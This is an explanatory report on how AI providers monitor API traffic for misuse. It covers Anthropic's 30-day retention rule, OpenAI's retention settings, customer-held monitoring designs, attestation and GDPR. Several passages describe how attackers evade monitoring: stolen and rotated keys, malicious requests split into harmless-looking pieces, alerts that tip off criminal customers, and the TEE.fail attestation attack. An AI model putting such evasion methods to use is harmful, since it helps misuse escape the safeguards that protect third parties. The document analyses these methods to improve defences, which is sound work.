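Usage figures can sometimes reveal a hijacked account without anyone reading its prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* describes how Grant De Swardt, a British consultant, noticed his Claude usage rise from 45 to 55 percent of his limit after he had stopped his own Claude services. Anthropic then told him that somebody had used a compromised session key to get into his account. But an attacker who uses a busy company's key sparingly would be much harder to notice this way.

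A provider could try to connect requests without keeping their text. It could store a short label for each one, such as "asks about remote access", or leave the text in storage that the customer controls, as OpenAI and Anthropic now both propose. But somebody has to choose the labels in advance, so they may record nothing useful about an attack that nobody foresaw.

### Ten thousand false alarms

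Providers also want context because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. The classifier is very accurate, but there are so many harmless requests that even a tiny error rate makes false alarms far outnumber real ones. If each alarm came from a different customer and the provider banned them all, it would ban about 100 innocent customers for every guilty one.

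Having people review every alarm, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours. Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading the prompts of people who had done nothing wrong.

Now suppose that software first compares each flagged request with the account's recent history, dismissing 99 percent of the false alarms and keeping 90 percent of the true ones. The reviewers then get about 100 false alarms and 89 true ones, which they can read in about 16 hours. But the provider misses 11 of the 100 harmful requests instead of one.

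With the extra step, human reviewers see about 9,900 fewer harmless requests, but the provider has to keep everyone's recent history because it cannot know in advance which accounts it will need to look up.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about half the alarms would be real. If careful vetting kept most criminals out, the share would be even smaller than in the first example. Vetting customers reduces the number of attacks, but it also makes each alarm less likely to be real unless the classifier takes the vetting into account.

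Providers can tolerate more false alarms when the consequences are mild. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious at launch, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. A customer whose harmless request is caught loses little, because a slightly weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic could not reasonably ban everyone whose session set off a classifier, or ask its staff to read all those sessions.

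### OpenAI's retention settings

OpenAI lets some API customers keep their content out of its abuse monitoring logs, but it reserves the right to make exceptions.

| Setting | Who has it | What OpenAI stores to monitor abuse | What can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | All API customers without another setting | Prompts, answers and metadata such as classifier outputs, for up to 30 days | A legal duty to keep data longer, or a reasonable need to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm |
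| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Customers that OpenAI has approved and that accept additional requirements | No customer content | OpenAI can exclude particular models for particular customers, after written notice; suspected child-abuse images |
| Zero data retention | The same | No customer content | The same |
| Safety Retention | Customers approved for either of the two previous settings, when OpenAI decides it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk | Content sent to the affected models that classifiers flag as a possible violation, which staff may read | It is itself an override, and does not change how OpenAI handles unflagged content |

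Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR treat abuse logs the same way but differ in how they treat data that OpenAI stores to make a feature work. For example, OpenAI's Responses API by default keeps each answer for at least 30 days so that the customer's software can retrieve it. ZDR turns this storage off, while Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves it available.

Even with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may store data for features that the setting does not cover, including uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations. Prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing the same long text, can also leave encrypted intermediate results on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. Customers with ZDR therefore still have to check which features their software uses.

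The exception for child sexual abuse images applies whichever setting the customer has. OpenAI scans image and file inputs when they arrive, and if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.

ZDR also gives customers more responsibility. Customers with either approved setting must make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies and carry out any moderation and reporting the law requires. If the six-person company got ZDR, it would have to watch for misuse by the shops' developers with far fewer staff than OpenAI has. OpenAI's promise to exclude customer content from the logs also doesn't cover classifier outputs.

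Safety Retention lets OpenAI respond to a specific danger without storing every customer's content. But it works only if OpenAI already has a reason to suspect severe risk and the classifier flags the right requests. It might not record Houze's two harmless questions.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it announced that it would require all traffic on these models, and on future models of similar or greater ability, to be retained for 30 days. The rule also covered customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned companies that using either model would void a negotiated zero-data-retention agreement for that traffic.

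The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already stored other customers' content. Those organisations could keep ZDR for older models by using the new ones in a separate workspace or, on Microsoft's cloud, a separate subscription.

Anthropic said at launch that it wanted the data to defend against complex and novel attacks, including new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to identify and reduce false positives. Its help page also lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

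In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Companies rarely adopt rules they expect to drive customers away unless they believe in the reason, so this is good evidence that Anthropic sincerely thought retention was essential, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was right.

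Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and has not disclosed its specific criteria for flagging. A safety system is more likely to flag the six-person company's lists of unrepaired security holes than most business documents, so Anthropic may end up keeping the content that the shops most want deleted longer than the rest.

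Amazon's Bedrock enforced the rule through a setting. At launch, AWS made both models unavailable until the customer chose a mode called `provider_data_share`, which let AWS keep prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic for up to 30 days. The control panel had no button for this, so a developer had to send a command. Even in this mode, AWS shared content only from models that required it. An administrator could also block the mode throughout a company, so that no team could give up ZDR by accident.

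In the July version of its help page, Anthropic nevertheless told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS". Unless AWS had already changed its practice, one of the two descriptions was wrong. AWS later dropped the sharing requirement, but a customer who compared the documents that summer could not have been sure which company held its prompts.

### The objections and the retreat

Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, was among the first to object. On June 10, Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new rule. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that if Anthropic's systems flagged such material, a rival company might see it during an investigation.

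The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. The value of those questions depends on AI developers never having a copy, so the objection applied even if no one at Anthropic misused the data.

Banks, hospitals and law firms had more practical difficulties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a company that adds another supplier to store its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Many firms are also subject to rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. They wanted their own trained staff to review any alarm, because the rules might not allow Anthropic's reviewers to see the material at all, even if those reviewers were few and carefully supervised.

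On August 19, OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by reaffirming zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models and previewing a system for detecting misuse across requests without showing the prompts to its staff. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called this an immediate "competitive wedge".

On September 1, Anthropic announced a system that would let customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Until that system was ready, it offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default and Anthropic chose who was eligible for the exception.

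The exception covers a customer's own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The six-person company would not qualify because it sells its app to shops, although Anthropic may agree separate terms for certain products built on Claude. Anthropic had designed its new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Within three months, large companies had a way to avoid the rule that a small software company might still have to accept.

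The retreat also weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was essential. Exempting large companies may be fairly safe, because they have their own security teams and are unlikely to be criminals. But criminals steal large companies' keys, and Anthropic argues that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. By offering ZDR for several months, it accepted that risk for some customers.

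### What the published cases show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which zero data retention (ZDR) was still available. The cases therefore show how attackers behave but do not directly test the rule for the strongest models.

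Two of the cases support the argument about stolen keys. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole one company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist rotated the keys to blend in with the owners' own requests, so usage figures might have looked normal.

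Anthropic describes these operations in such detail that it almost certainly had stored text. It does not explain how it first detected either attacker, so it may have used the logs to discover the attacks or only to reconstruct them afterwards. Both attackers continued for weeks, which suggests that any text stored from the owners' accounts did not lead to quick detection.

In another case, a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's review confirmed the tip and identified the organisation behind the account. Stored conversations can help in such a review even if no automated system flagged anything, but the provider could also start saving an account's content when the tip arrives.

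Some attacks happen too fast for later analysis to prevent them. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To stop an attack like this, a classifier has to block the requests as they arrive. Logs can still help the provider warn the victim and catch the attacker's next campaign.

Stored transcripts let a provider look for misuse after its filters fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, a fault let contractors who rate Claude's answers for Anthropic's data vendors use the company's models without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The fault also stopped Anthropic from recording what those classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.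 According to rud.is, the company ran a newer classifier over the transcripts it still had. Excluding authorised safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Anthropic could not have made that check without stored text. The fault lasted eleven months, so keeping text for 30 days would have preserved only about the last month's. The case supports keeping text much longer than 30 days, at least for contractors, who have less reason than customers to expect Anthropic to delete their work.

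Anthropic has published little to justify choosing 30 days. In its September announcement, it argues only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". Forrester points out that the figure matches the 30 days in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, but that order concerns access to models before their release, not how long an attack takes. OpenAI's default logs also last up to 30 days, so the simplest explanation may be that this period is customary.

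The two stolen-key campaigns lasted about three weeks and a month, so keeping requests for 30 days seems reasonable. A shorter period might also have worked, since a provider can notice a campaign without seeing all of it, and a week of an attacker's requests might have been enough. But a patient attacker who knows the limit could wait 31 days between steps.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing, for each attack it detected, the age of the oldest request it needed. This would not reveal any customer's content. If a week were enough in nearly every case, Anthropic could shorten the period to seven days and hold less than a quarter as much unflagged text that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

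## Monitoring when the customer holds the data

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a way to look for misuse across many requests while the customer stores the text. The provider's software scans the text, and the provider's staff see only a short alert. This largely addresses the concern that staff will read confidential prompts. But it also leaves the evidence with the customer, who may be responsible for the misuse.

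### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's safety systems for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) used to judge each request separately. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, the company previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which compares related requests. For a bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank's software sends a prompt, the usual classifiers check it, and the model answers.
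2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the bank controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine them together with related requests.
4. If the systems find a likely risk, the bank gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The bank investigates from its own records and can choose to send OpenAI some of the text, for instance to appeal.

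OpenAI's staff cannot open the text even after a flag, but OpenAI still keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for a person to review.

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for content stored on its own servers. The customer would control the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists a similar setting called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI can impose this setting in place of ZDR for a particular model and keep the customer's content in encrypted logs.

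The documentation does not specify who holds the keys to those logs. OpenAI excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that it has some way to decrypt it. A customer that OpenAI moves to this setting should ask who holds the keys, because if OpenAI does, the customer is relying on OpenAI's promise not to look at the content.

For at least two of its main APIs, Private Retention may keep flagged content and only a sample of other requests. This protects privacy better than keeping everything, but it weakens detection. In the earlier example of two harmless-looking questions asked on Monday and Thursday, a provider that kept one in ten unflagged requests would have only a 10 percent chance of having kept Monday's question.

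OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. Customers who want to use it with zero data retention must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

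### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after customers objected to its 30-day retention rule, and opened a public beta for eligible customers on November 23. EFS keeps the 30-day retention period but changes where the data is stored. Metz describes the arrangement in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, based on an interview with Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the prompts and answers in occasional 15-minute sessions.

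The scans look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a key. When they find something, the system creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports to Anthropic. Anthropic gets its own alert and some monitoring metadata but cannot open the prompts or answers.

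Wells Fargo, which helped shape the design, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly, and that they can include the model's reasoning. Anthropic may want to keep the reasoning from people who would use it to copy the model. A bank would be wise to keep its own readable logs so that it can match a flagged transcript to an employee and a project.

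EFS covers requests sent through Anthropic's Messages API, the usual route for prompts. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents, so a bank that uses those features still has to check what Anthropic stores. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer.

The table shows how the designs stood in early December 2026.

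| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers, in encrypted form | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer in the August plan; current documentation does not specify | Customer, if it turns this option on |
| What does the analysis | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service |
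| What the customer receives | Full alert | Full alert in the August plan | Safety Case, without prompts or answers |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Category and severity in the August plan | Alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who can review flagged text | Customer | Customer, from its own records; OpenAI's staff if the law requires it | Customer |
| Who can cut off access | OpenAI for the account, the customer for its own users | The same | Anthropic for the account, the customer for its own users |
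| State of the rollout | Began in September; needs approval | A setting that OpenAI can apply to particular customers and models | Public beta; support on Microsoft's cloud still to come |

Before Anthropic announced EFS, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic has accepted much the same division for eligible customers.

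### Keys that the customer manages

A customer-managed key is kept in a key service that the customer controls, usually at its cloud company. Typically, software encrypts each conversation with a fresh key, uses the key service to encrypt that key, and stores the encrypted conversation and the encrypted key together. To read the conversation later, the software must send a request to the key service to decrypt the fresh key. The customer can log these requests and refuse them. If the customer destroys the customer-managed key, all the stored conversations become unreadable, including any backups.

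This protects the bank well against a thief who copies the storage, but less against the provider, whose software normally needs permission to use the key. OpenAI's instructions for a related product, Enterprise Key Management, let customers add their own restrictions as long as OpenAI can still encrypt and decrypt through the customer's key service. A bank with such a key can see when OpenAI's software uses it and can stop further use, but the log doesn't show what the software did with the text.

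A key for stored data also does not protect the data while the model is answering, because the model computes on readable text in the memory of a machine that the provider or a cloud company runs.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects text in memory by using features of the chip to isolate a program and encrypt its memory, so the machine's administrators cannot look inside while the program runs. OpenAI is applying this to the model itself in Private Inference, which it introduced in September. The company began a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Private Inference hides the prompt from OpenAI while the model works on it, whereas PSP searches for misuse.

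The bank needs to know that the machine at the other end really has this protection and is running the agreed program. Remote attestation provides the proof:

1. As the program loads, the chip computes a hash of it.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The bank's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the bank trusts.
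4. If they match, the bank's software sends the prompt, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

Attestation establishes which code is running, but that code may still do something the bank dislikes. For example, if the monitoring program copied whole prompts into its alerts, the chip would still sign the program's hash. Someone therefore has to read the code, and customers need a way to notice when the provider changes it. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype built on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, attests both the main processor and the graphics chip that runs the model, and adds a tamper-proof log of the software.

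Updates are difficult because every new version of the monitor has a new hash. A provider that learns of an attack wants to change its monitor the same day, while a bank may want a month to examine the change. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and security incidents among the difficulties of using these techniques for safety checks. Tetali leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, so the company has probably met these difficulties in its own work.

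A fixed format for alerts limits how much can leak. If the program can report only 20 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 80 possible alerts. Each one carries a little over six bits of information, less than a single letter in an ordinary text file, so it could not contain a client's name. But OpenAI would still know which customer the alert concerned and when, and "biological weapons, high" next to a drug company's name is sensitive even without the prompt.

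Customers also have to trust others besides the provider. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems, and concludes that the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption. People with physical access to the server may also be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel chips use for attestation. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass the bank's check. Outside hackers rarely have physical access to the server, but the data centre's staff do.

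### A bank with a dishonest employee

Suppose an employee in a bank's IT department uses Claude over two weeks to write malware to attack another company. He asks for it in small, harmless-looking pieces. Classifiers that judge each request separately may miss it, but a scan of the stored conversations has a fair chance of connecting the pieces.

The Safety Case goes to the bank's security team, which can find out who logged in, what his job is and whether anyone approved the work. A reviewer at Anthropic would know little of this. The bank can also suspend him within minutes without disturbing its other users, whereas Anthropic's simplest remedy would be to disable a key that hundreds of people might share. Review by the customer is probably better here than review by the provider, and it is more private.

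The prompts remain in the bank's storage for 30 days, and the bank can copy them before they expire. The main danger is that the employee runs the storage or receives the alerts himself, so the bank should give those jobs to different people. Anthropic's separate alert also helps, because the employee cannot delete it and Anthropic can contact somebody more senior if no report comes back.

The company that the employee meant to attack is worse off when the bank holds the prompts. If Anthropic held them, it might find the company's name and send a warning. Anthropic sees only a category, so it cannot know whom to warn. The bank could warn the company, but it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly.

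### A bank with a stolen key

If a criminal steals the bank's API key, copies of the criminal's requests are saved in the bank's storage. The provider might notice unfamiliar internet addresses or a sudden change in volume, while the monitoring software might detect that someone is using the bank's account to map the bank's own network. The bank, unlike the provider, can also compare the requests with what its own systems sent.

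Either of them can then stop the attack by disabling the key. The stored prompts are especially useful afterwards because they show which systems the criminal asked about. Under zero data retention without such monitoring, the bank might have no record of the criminal's prompts.

If a bank's scan ran once a day, an attack as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliate's could easily be over before the first alert. A criminal with full control of the cloud account could also delete the stored prompts, switch off the key and suppress the alerts. The bank can guard against this by keeping the data in a separate account, in storage that blocks deletion for 30 days. The provider can also treat a sudden loss of access to the storage as an alarm.

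### A customer that is the criminal

Suppose a criminal group registers a company, passes the identity and business checks, obtains customer-held storage, and uses the model to prepare attacks on hospitals. The real-time classifiers still check every request, and the later scans may find the pattern, but the detailed alert goes to the criminals.

Under these AI designs, a customer who is deliberately misusing the model learns that the monitor has flagged them, and in Anthropic's design they also learn which conversations were flagged. They can then change their method, delete the prompts and report that the work was an authorised test. US law, by contrast, forbids banks to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report filed on that customer, because a criminal who is warned can hide the evidence.

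The provider can still close the account. It has the alert, the metadata, the payment details and any identity documents it collected. That may be enough to refuse further business, but it is weak evidence for a prosecution. Police could serve a warrant on the cloud company that stores the prompts, but if the group has destroyed its key, they may get only unreadable data.

A provider could reduce the problem by keeping a hash of every stored conversation, computed from the text and a random number stored beside it. The provider could not read the conversation from the hash. If the customer later produced a conversation to defend itself, the provider could check whether anyone had altered it. A missing conversation would be suspicious, but the provider could not recover what the customer had deleted.

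Vetting is the other defence. EFS is open only to eligible customers, and OpenAI has to approve ZDR, so a new company with no history should find both hard to get. Criminals can more easily steal a key or open an ordinary account, though an ordinary account leaves its prompts with the provider. Customer-held monitoring makes due diligence more important, because a provider that can't read the evidence is less able to correct a mistake about a customer later.

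This is also why the designs suit banks better than small firms. A bank has a security team, regulators and a strong interest in catching its own dishonest employees. The six-person company has the same need for confidentiality but nobody whose job is to review alerts. Anthropic is working to support apps like the company's when they serve customers eligible for EFS, but small online shops may not be eligible.

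### False alarms that the provider cannot read

Most alarms are false when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, comparing each flagged request with the account's history still left about 100 false alarms and 89 true ones. A provider with access to the text could read all of those requests in about two days, but if it sees only a category and a severity for each, it can't tell which alarms are true.

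A provider could respond to alerts in steps, first applying stricter filters to the affected key, then asking the customer for an explanation, and suspending the account only if the alerts continue or the customer doesn't answer. Suspending every flagged customer would cut off about as many innocent customers as guilty ones, while waiting for all of them to reply would give the guilty ones more time. Responding in steps would work reasonably well for a bank that answers the same afternoon. An attack already under way needs a faster response, even at the risk of cutting off an innocent customer for a few hours.

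The provider must also decide how much to trust the customer's answer. It can't verify an individual report of a false alarm, but it can compare reports across customers. If 50 similar banks confirm about half of their alerts and another bank dismisses all 40 of its own, the provider has reason to look more closely at that bank.

A wrongly flagged customer may have to give up some confidentiality to clear itself. OpenAI lets customers share relevant information when they appeal, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported in August that the company had given few other details about how it would handle false positives. A law firm may not be free to share a flagged prompt that contains a client's secrets. The firm could remove the names, or both sides could agree on an outside reviewer bound to secrecy. With attestation, the provider could also run a newer classifier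 over the text on protected hardware and receive only the new result.

Correcting the classifier itself is harder. Exame reports that Anthropic does not use EFS data to train its models or classifiers. Anthropic can learn from customers' reports that, say, 70 percent of its alerts about malicious software are wrong, but not which phrases cause the mistakes. This is a drawback of the new design, because reducing false positives was one of Anthropic's original reasons for storing the text. Customers who want fewer false alarms could volunteer examples that contain nothing confidential.

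### Attacks spread over several customers

Suppose a criminal has stolen keys from two banks and sends Monday's question with one and Thursday's with the other. Each bank then stores one harmless question. A scan that examines each bank's data separately won't alert either bank, and neither has any right to see the other's data.

Anthropic stores data partly to compare activity across accounts, but some comparisons can be made without the text. When customers hold their own prompts, a provider can still see shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which were two of the clues to the Chinese laboratories' copying campaign. The campaign also used repeated prompts, which can be found only by comparing content.

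A program could derive a short fingerprint from each prompt, so that similar prompts have similar fingerprints, and compare these across customers. That might catch the repeated prompts, but probably not the two questions, which differ in wording and subject. The fingerprints would also reveal some information, such as that two rival banks were asking about the same takeover target. Running the comparison on attested hardware and releasing only the alerts would reduce that risk. The program would still have to read both banks' data and store some information from each, and every bank would have to agree to this.

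Gogia also notes that a system cannot detect behaviour that unfolds over weeks unless it stores some information between scans. A customer should therefore ask what the monitoring software keeps after each scan, as well as where the prompts are stored. Even a short summary, such as "has asked about remote access three times", is a record of what somebody wrote.

### Whether a machine's reading is an intrusion

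Anthropic offers some customers a log of when its staff open their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that automated safety classifiers and abuse-detection systems do not create log entries, because they process content as part of normal operation.

There is a good case for drawing the line there. A human reviewer might gossip about a client, trade on news of a merger or recognise a neighbour's medical history, which a classifier can't do. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and people have accepted spam filters and virus scanners in their email for decades. If the main harm of lost privacy is that other people learn something they shouldn't, a scan that finds nothing and stores nothing does very little harm.

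The opposing argument is that people also care about being judged. The model processes a prompt to help the sender, while the monitor processes it to judge whether the sender is dangerous. If a researcher loses access because of an alert, it makes little difference to her whether a person or a program raised it. She may start avoiding lawful questions about malicious software even if she never triggers an alert. Scale makes this worse. Human reviewers can read only a few thousand prompts a month, but software can read all of them, and a small change to the software can make it look for new subjects.

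Reading by machine is best seen as a milder form of inspection. It exposes much less than reading by a person, but its results can have the same consequences. A provider that tells customers "nobody reads your data" should add that software examines all of it and can trigger an alert. A bank needs to know both facts to decide sensibly whether to accept the arrangement and to explain it to its own clients.

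Customer-held monitoring may be worse for the bank's employees than review by the provider. A reviewer at Anthropic would hardly care that an employee had asked Claude how to complain about her manager, but somebody at the bank might. She is safer if the software looks only for a short, published list of serious harms. Attestation can help enforce that limit, because adding a category would change the program's hash. This protects her if someone who represents the employees must approve the change, since the bank might welcome the new category.

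## How data-protection law applies to identity checks and monitoring

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person. This includes the founder whose passport a provider checks when a company applies for API access, and the patients, employees and shoppers named in the company's prompts. Most of the people named don't know which provider receives the prompts. The GDPR applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU, and European businesses must bind their American suppliers to its main rules by contract. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

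The regulation does not forbid identity checks or monitoring, but a company needs a legal basis for each. The face scan is the hardest part of an identity check to justify. Monitoring is difficult to justify because the provider inspects data it holds on someone else's behalf, some of which may concern people's health.

### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires more. When Claude checks a shop's code for the six-person company, Anthropic is following an instruction, so it is a processor for any personal data in that code. If a processor itself determines the purposes and means of processing, it is considered a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

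Providers can argue that monitoring is part of the customer's instructions. For example, customers who accept OpenAI's services agreement allow it to use their content to prevent abuse. Article 32 of the GDPR also requires processors to keep data secure, and a scan that catches a stolen key helps protect the customer's data.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) treat a contract as useful but not always decisive evidence of who the controller is. The Board, which brings together the national regulators, looks at who actually decides why and how to use the data. A processor may choose practical details such as the software, but the controller must decide the essential ones, including which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it.

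Anthropic's 30-day retention rule looks much like a controller's decision. Anthropic chose the purpose, the period and the reviewers, and it applied the rule even to customers who had negotiated zero data retention. Its best counterargument is that the European Data Protection Board accepts that the provider of a standardised service can be a processor if the customer gets a detailed description and actively approves it. Anthropic published its practices, and a customer who disliked them could stay with an older model. But a customer such as a shop gains little from a search for bioweapons research across thousands of other accounts, and it cannot instruct Anthropic to stop.

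The provider's role probably depends on the kind of monitoring. A provider that scans for stolen keys to serve the customer fits the role of a processor. A provider that keeps content against the customer's wishes, compares it across customers and lets its own staff read it to protect the public is probably a controller for that monitoring, whatever the contract calls it. Microsoft's data protection addendum of January 2020 openly listed the fight against fraud and cyberattacks among the operations for which Microsoft accepted the duties of an independent controller.

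The customer may share the responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A company that builds a provider's API into its product might be in a similar position if it knows the provider will use the content for its own purposes.

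A provider that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis and, in principle, must inform the people whose data appears in the prompts. It must also answer their requests for access or deletion, although it may be unable to tell who they are.

### Identity checks

Anthropic is the controller for identity documents and Persona is its processor, but Persona is also allowed to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Persona may be a controller for that use, because it benefits Persona's other clients. The use is also hard to reconcile with a promise on the same help page that the data is used only to confirm the applicant's identity.

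Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it. EU sanctions law gives companies a reason to check customers' names against a list, but the AI Act leaves customer vetting optional, so a provider that demands a passport and a selfie usually has to rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which the Court of Justice requires: the company must pursue a lawful, real and precisely stated interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's rights must not outweigh it.

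The GDPR's recitals recognise fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so the first condition is easy to meet if the provider is specific about its purpose. "Stopping banned customers from opening new accounts" is specific enough to test, and much more specific than "enforcing our policies".

Whether an identity check is necessary depends on what the customer wants to use. A provider has a strong case for checking someone who wants a model with weaker cyber safeguards, but a weak case for checking someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, particularly if a payment card and a usage limit would deal with most of the risk.

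The face scan needs a further justification under Article 9, which prohibits using biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. A passport photograph becomes biometric data in this sense only when software measures the face and compares it with another image. The exceptions do not include a company's legitimate interests, so in practice the provider needs the applicant's explicit consent.

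OpenAI's applicants consent before the scan, but consent is valid only if they are free to refuse. A founder who would lose a feature her business depends on has little freedom to refuse. An employee whose manager has told him to complete the check has even less, and European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely to something their employer wants. The provider could solve this by offering another route, such as a video call in which a person compares the face with the document by eye.

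EU member states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet lets people prove their name or age to a company without giving it a face scan. Once most Europeans can get a wallet, Anthropic, which rejects digital documents, will find it harder to argue that the selfie is necessary.

Minimisation and storage limits also affect where the images are stored. In a 2024 opinion on facial recognition at airports, the European Data Protection Board accepted systems in which passengers hold their own face templates or the only key to them. It rejected central storage under the airport's or airline's control. An AI API provider needs to compare the face only once, so it could have its vendor delete the template within minutes and keep just the result, the date and perhaps a coded document number to detect repeat applications. Under German law, a company may copy a German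 identity card only with the holder's consent, and the copy must be recognisable as a copy.

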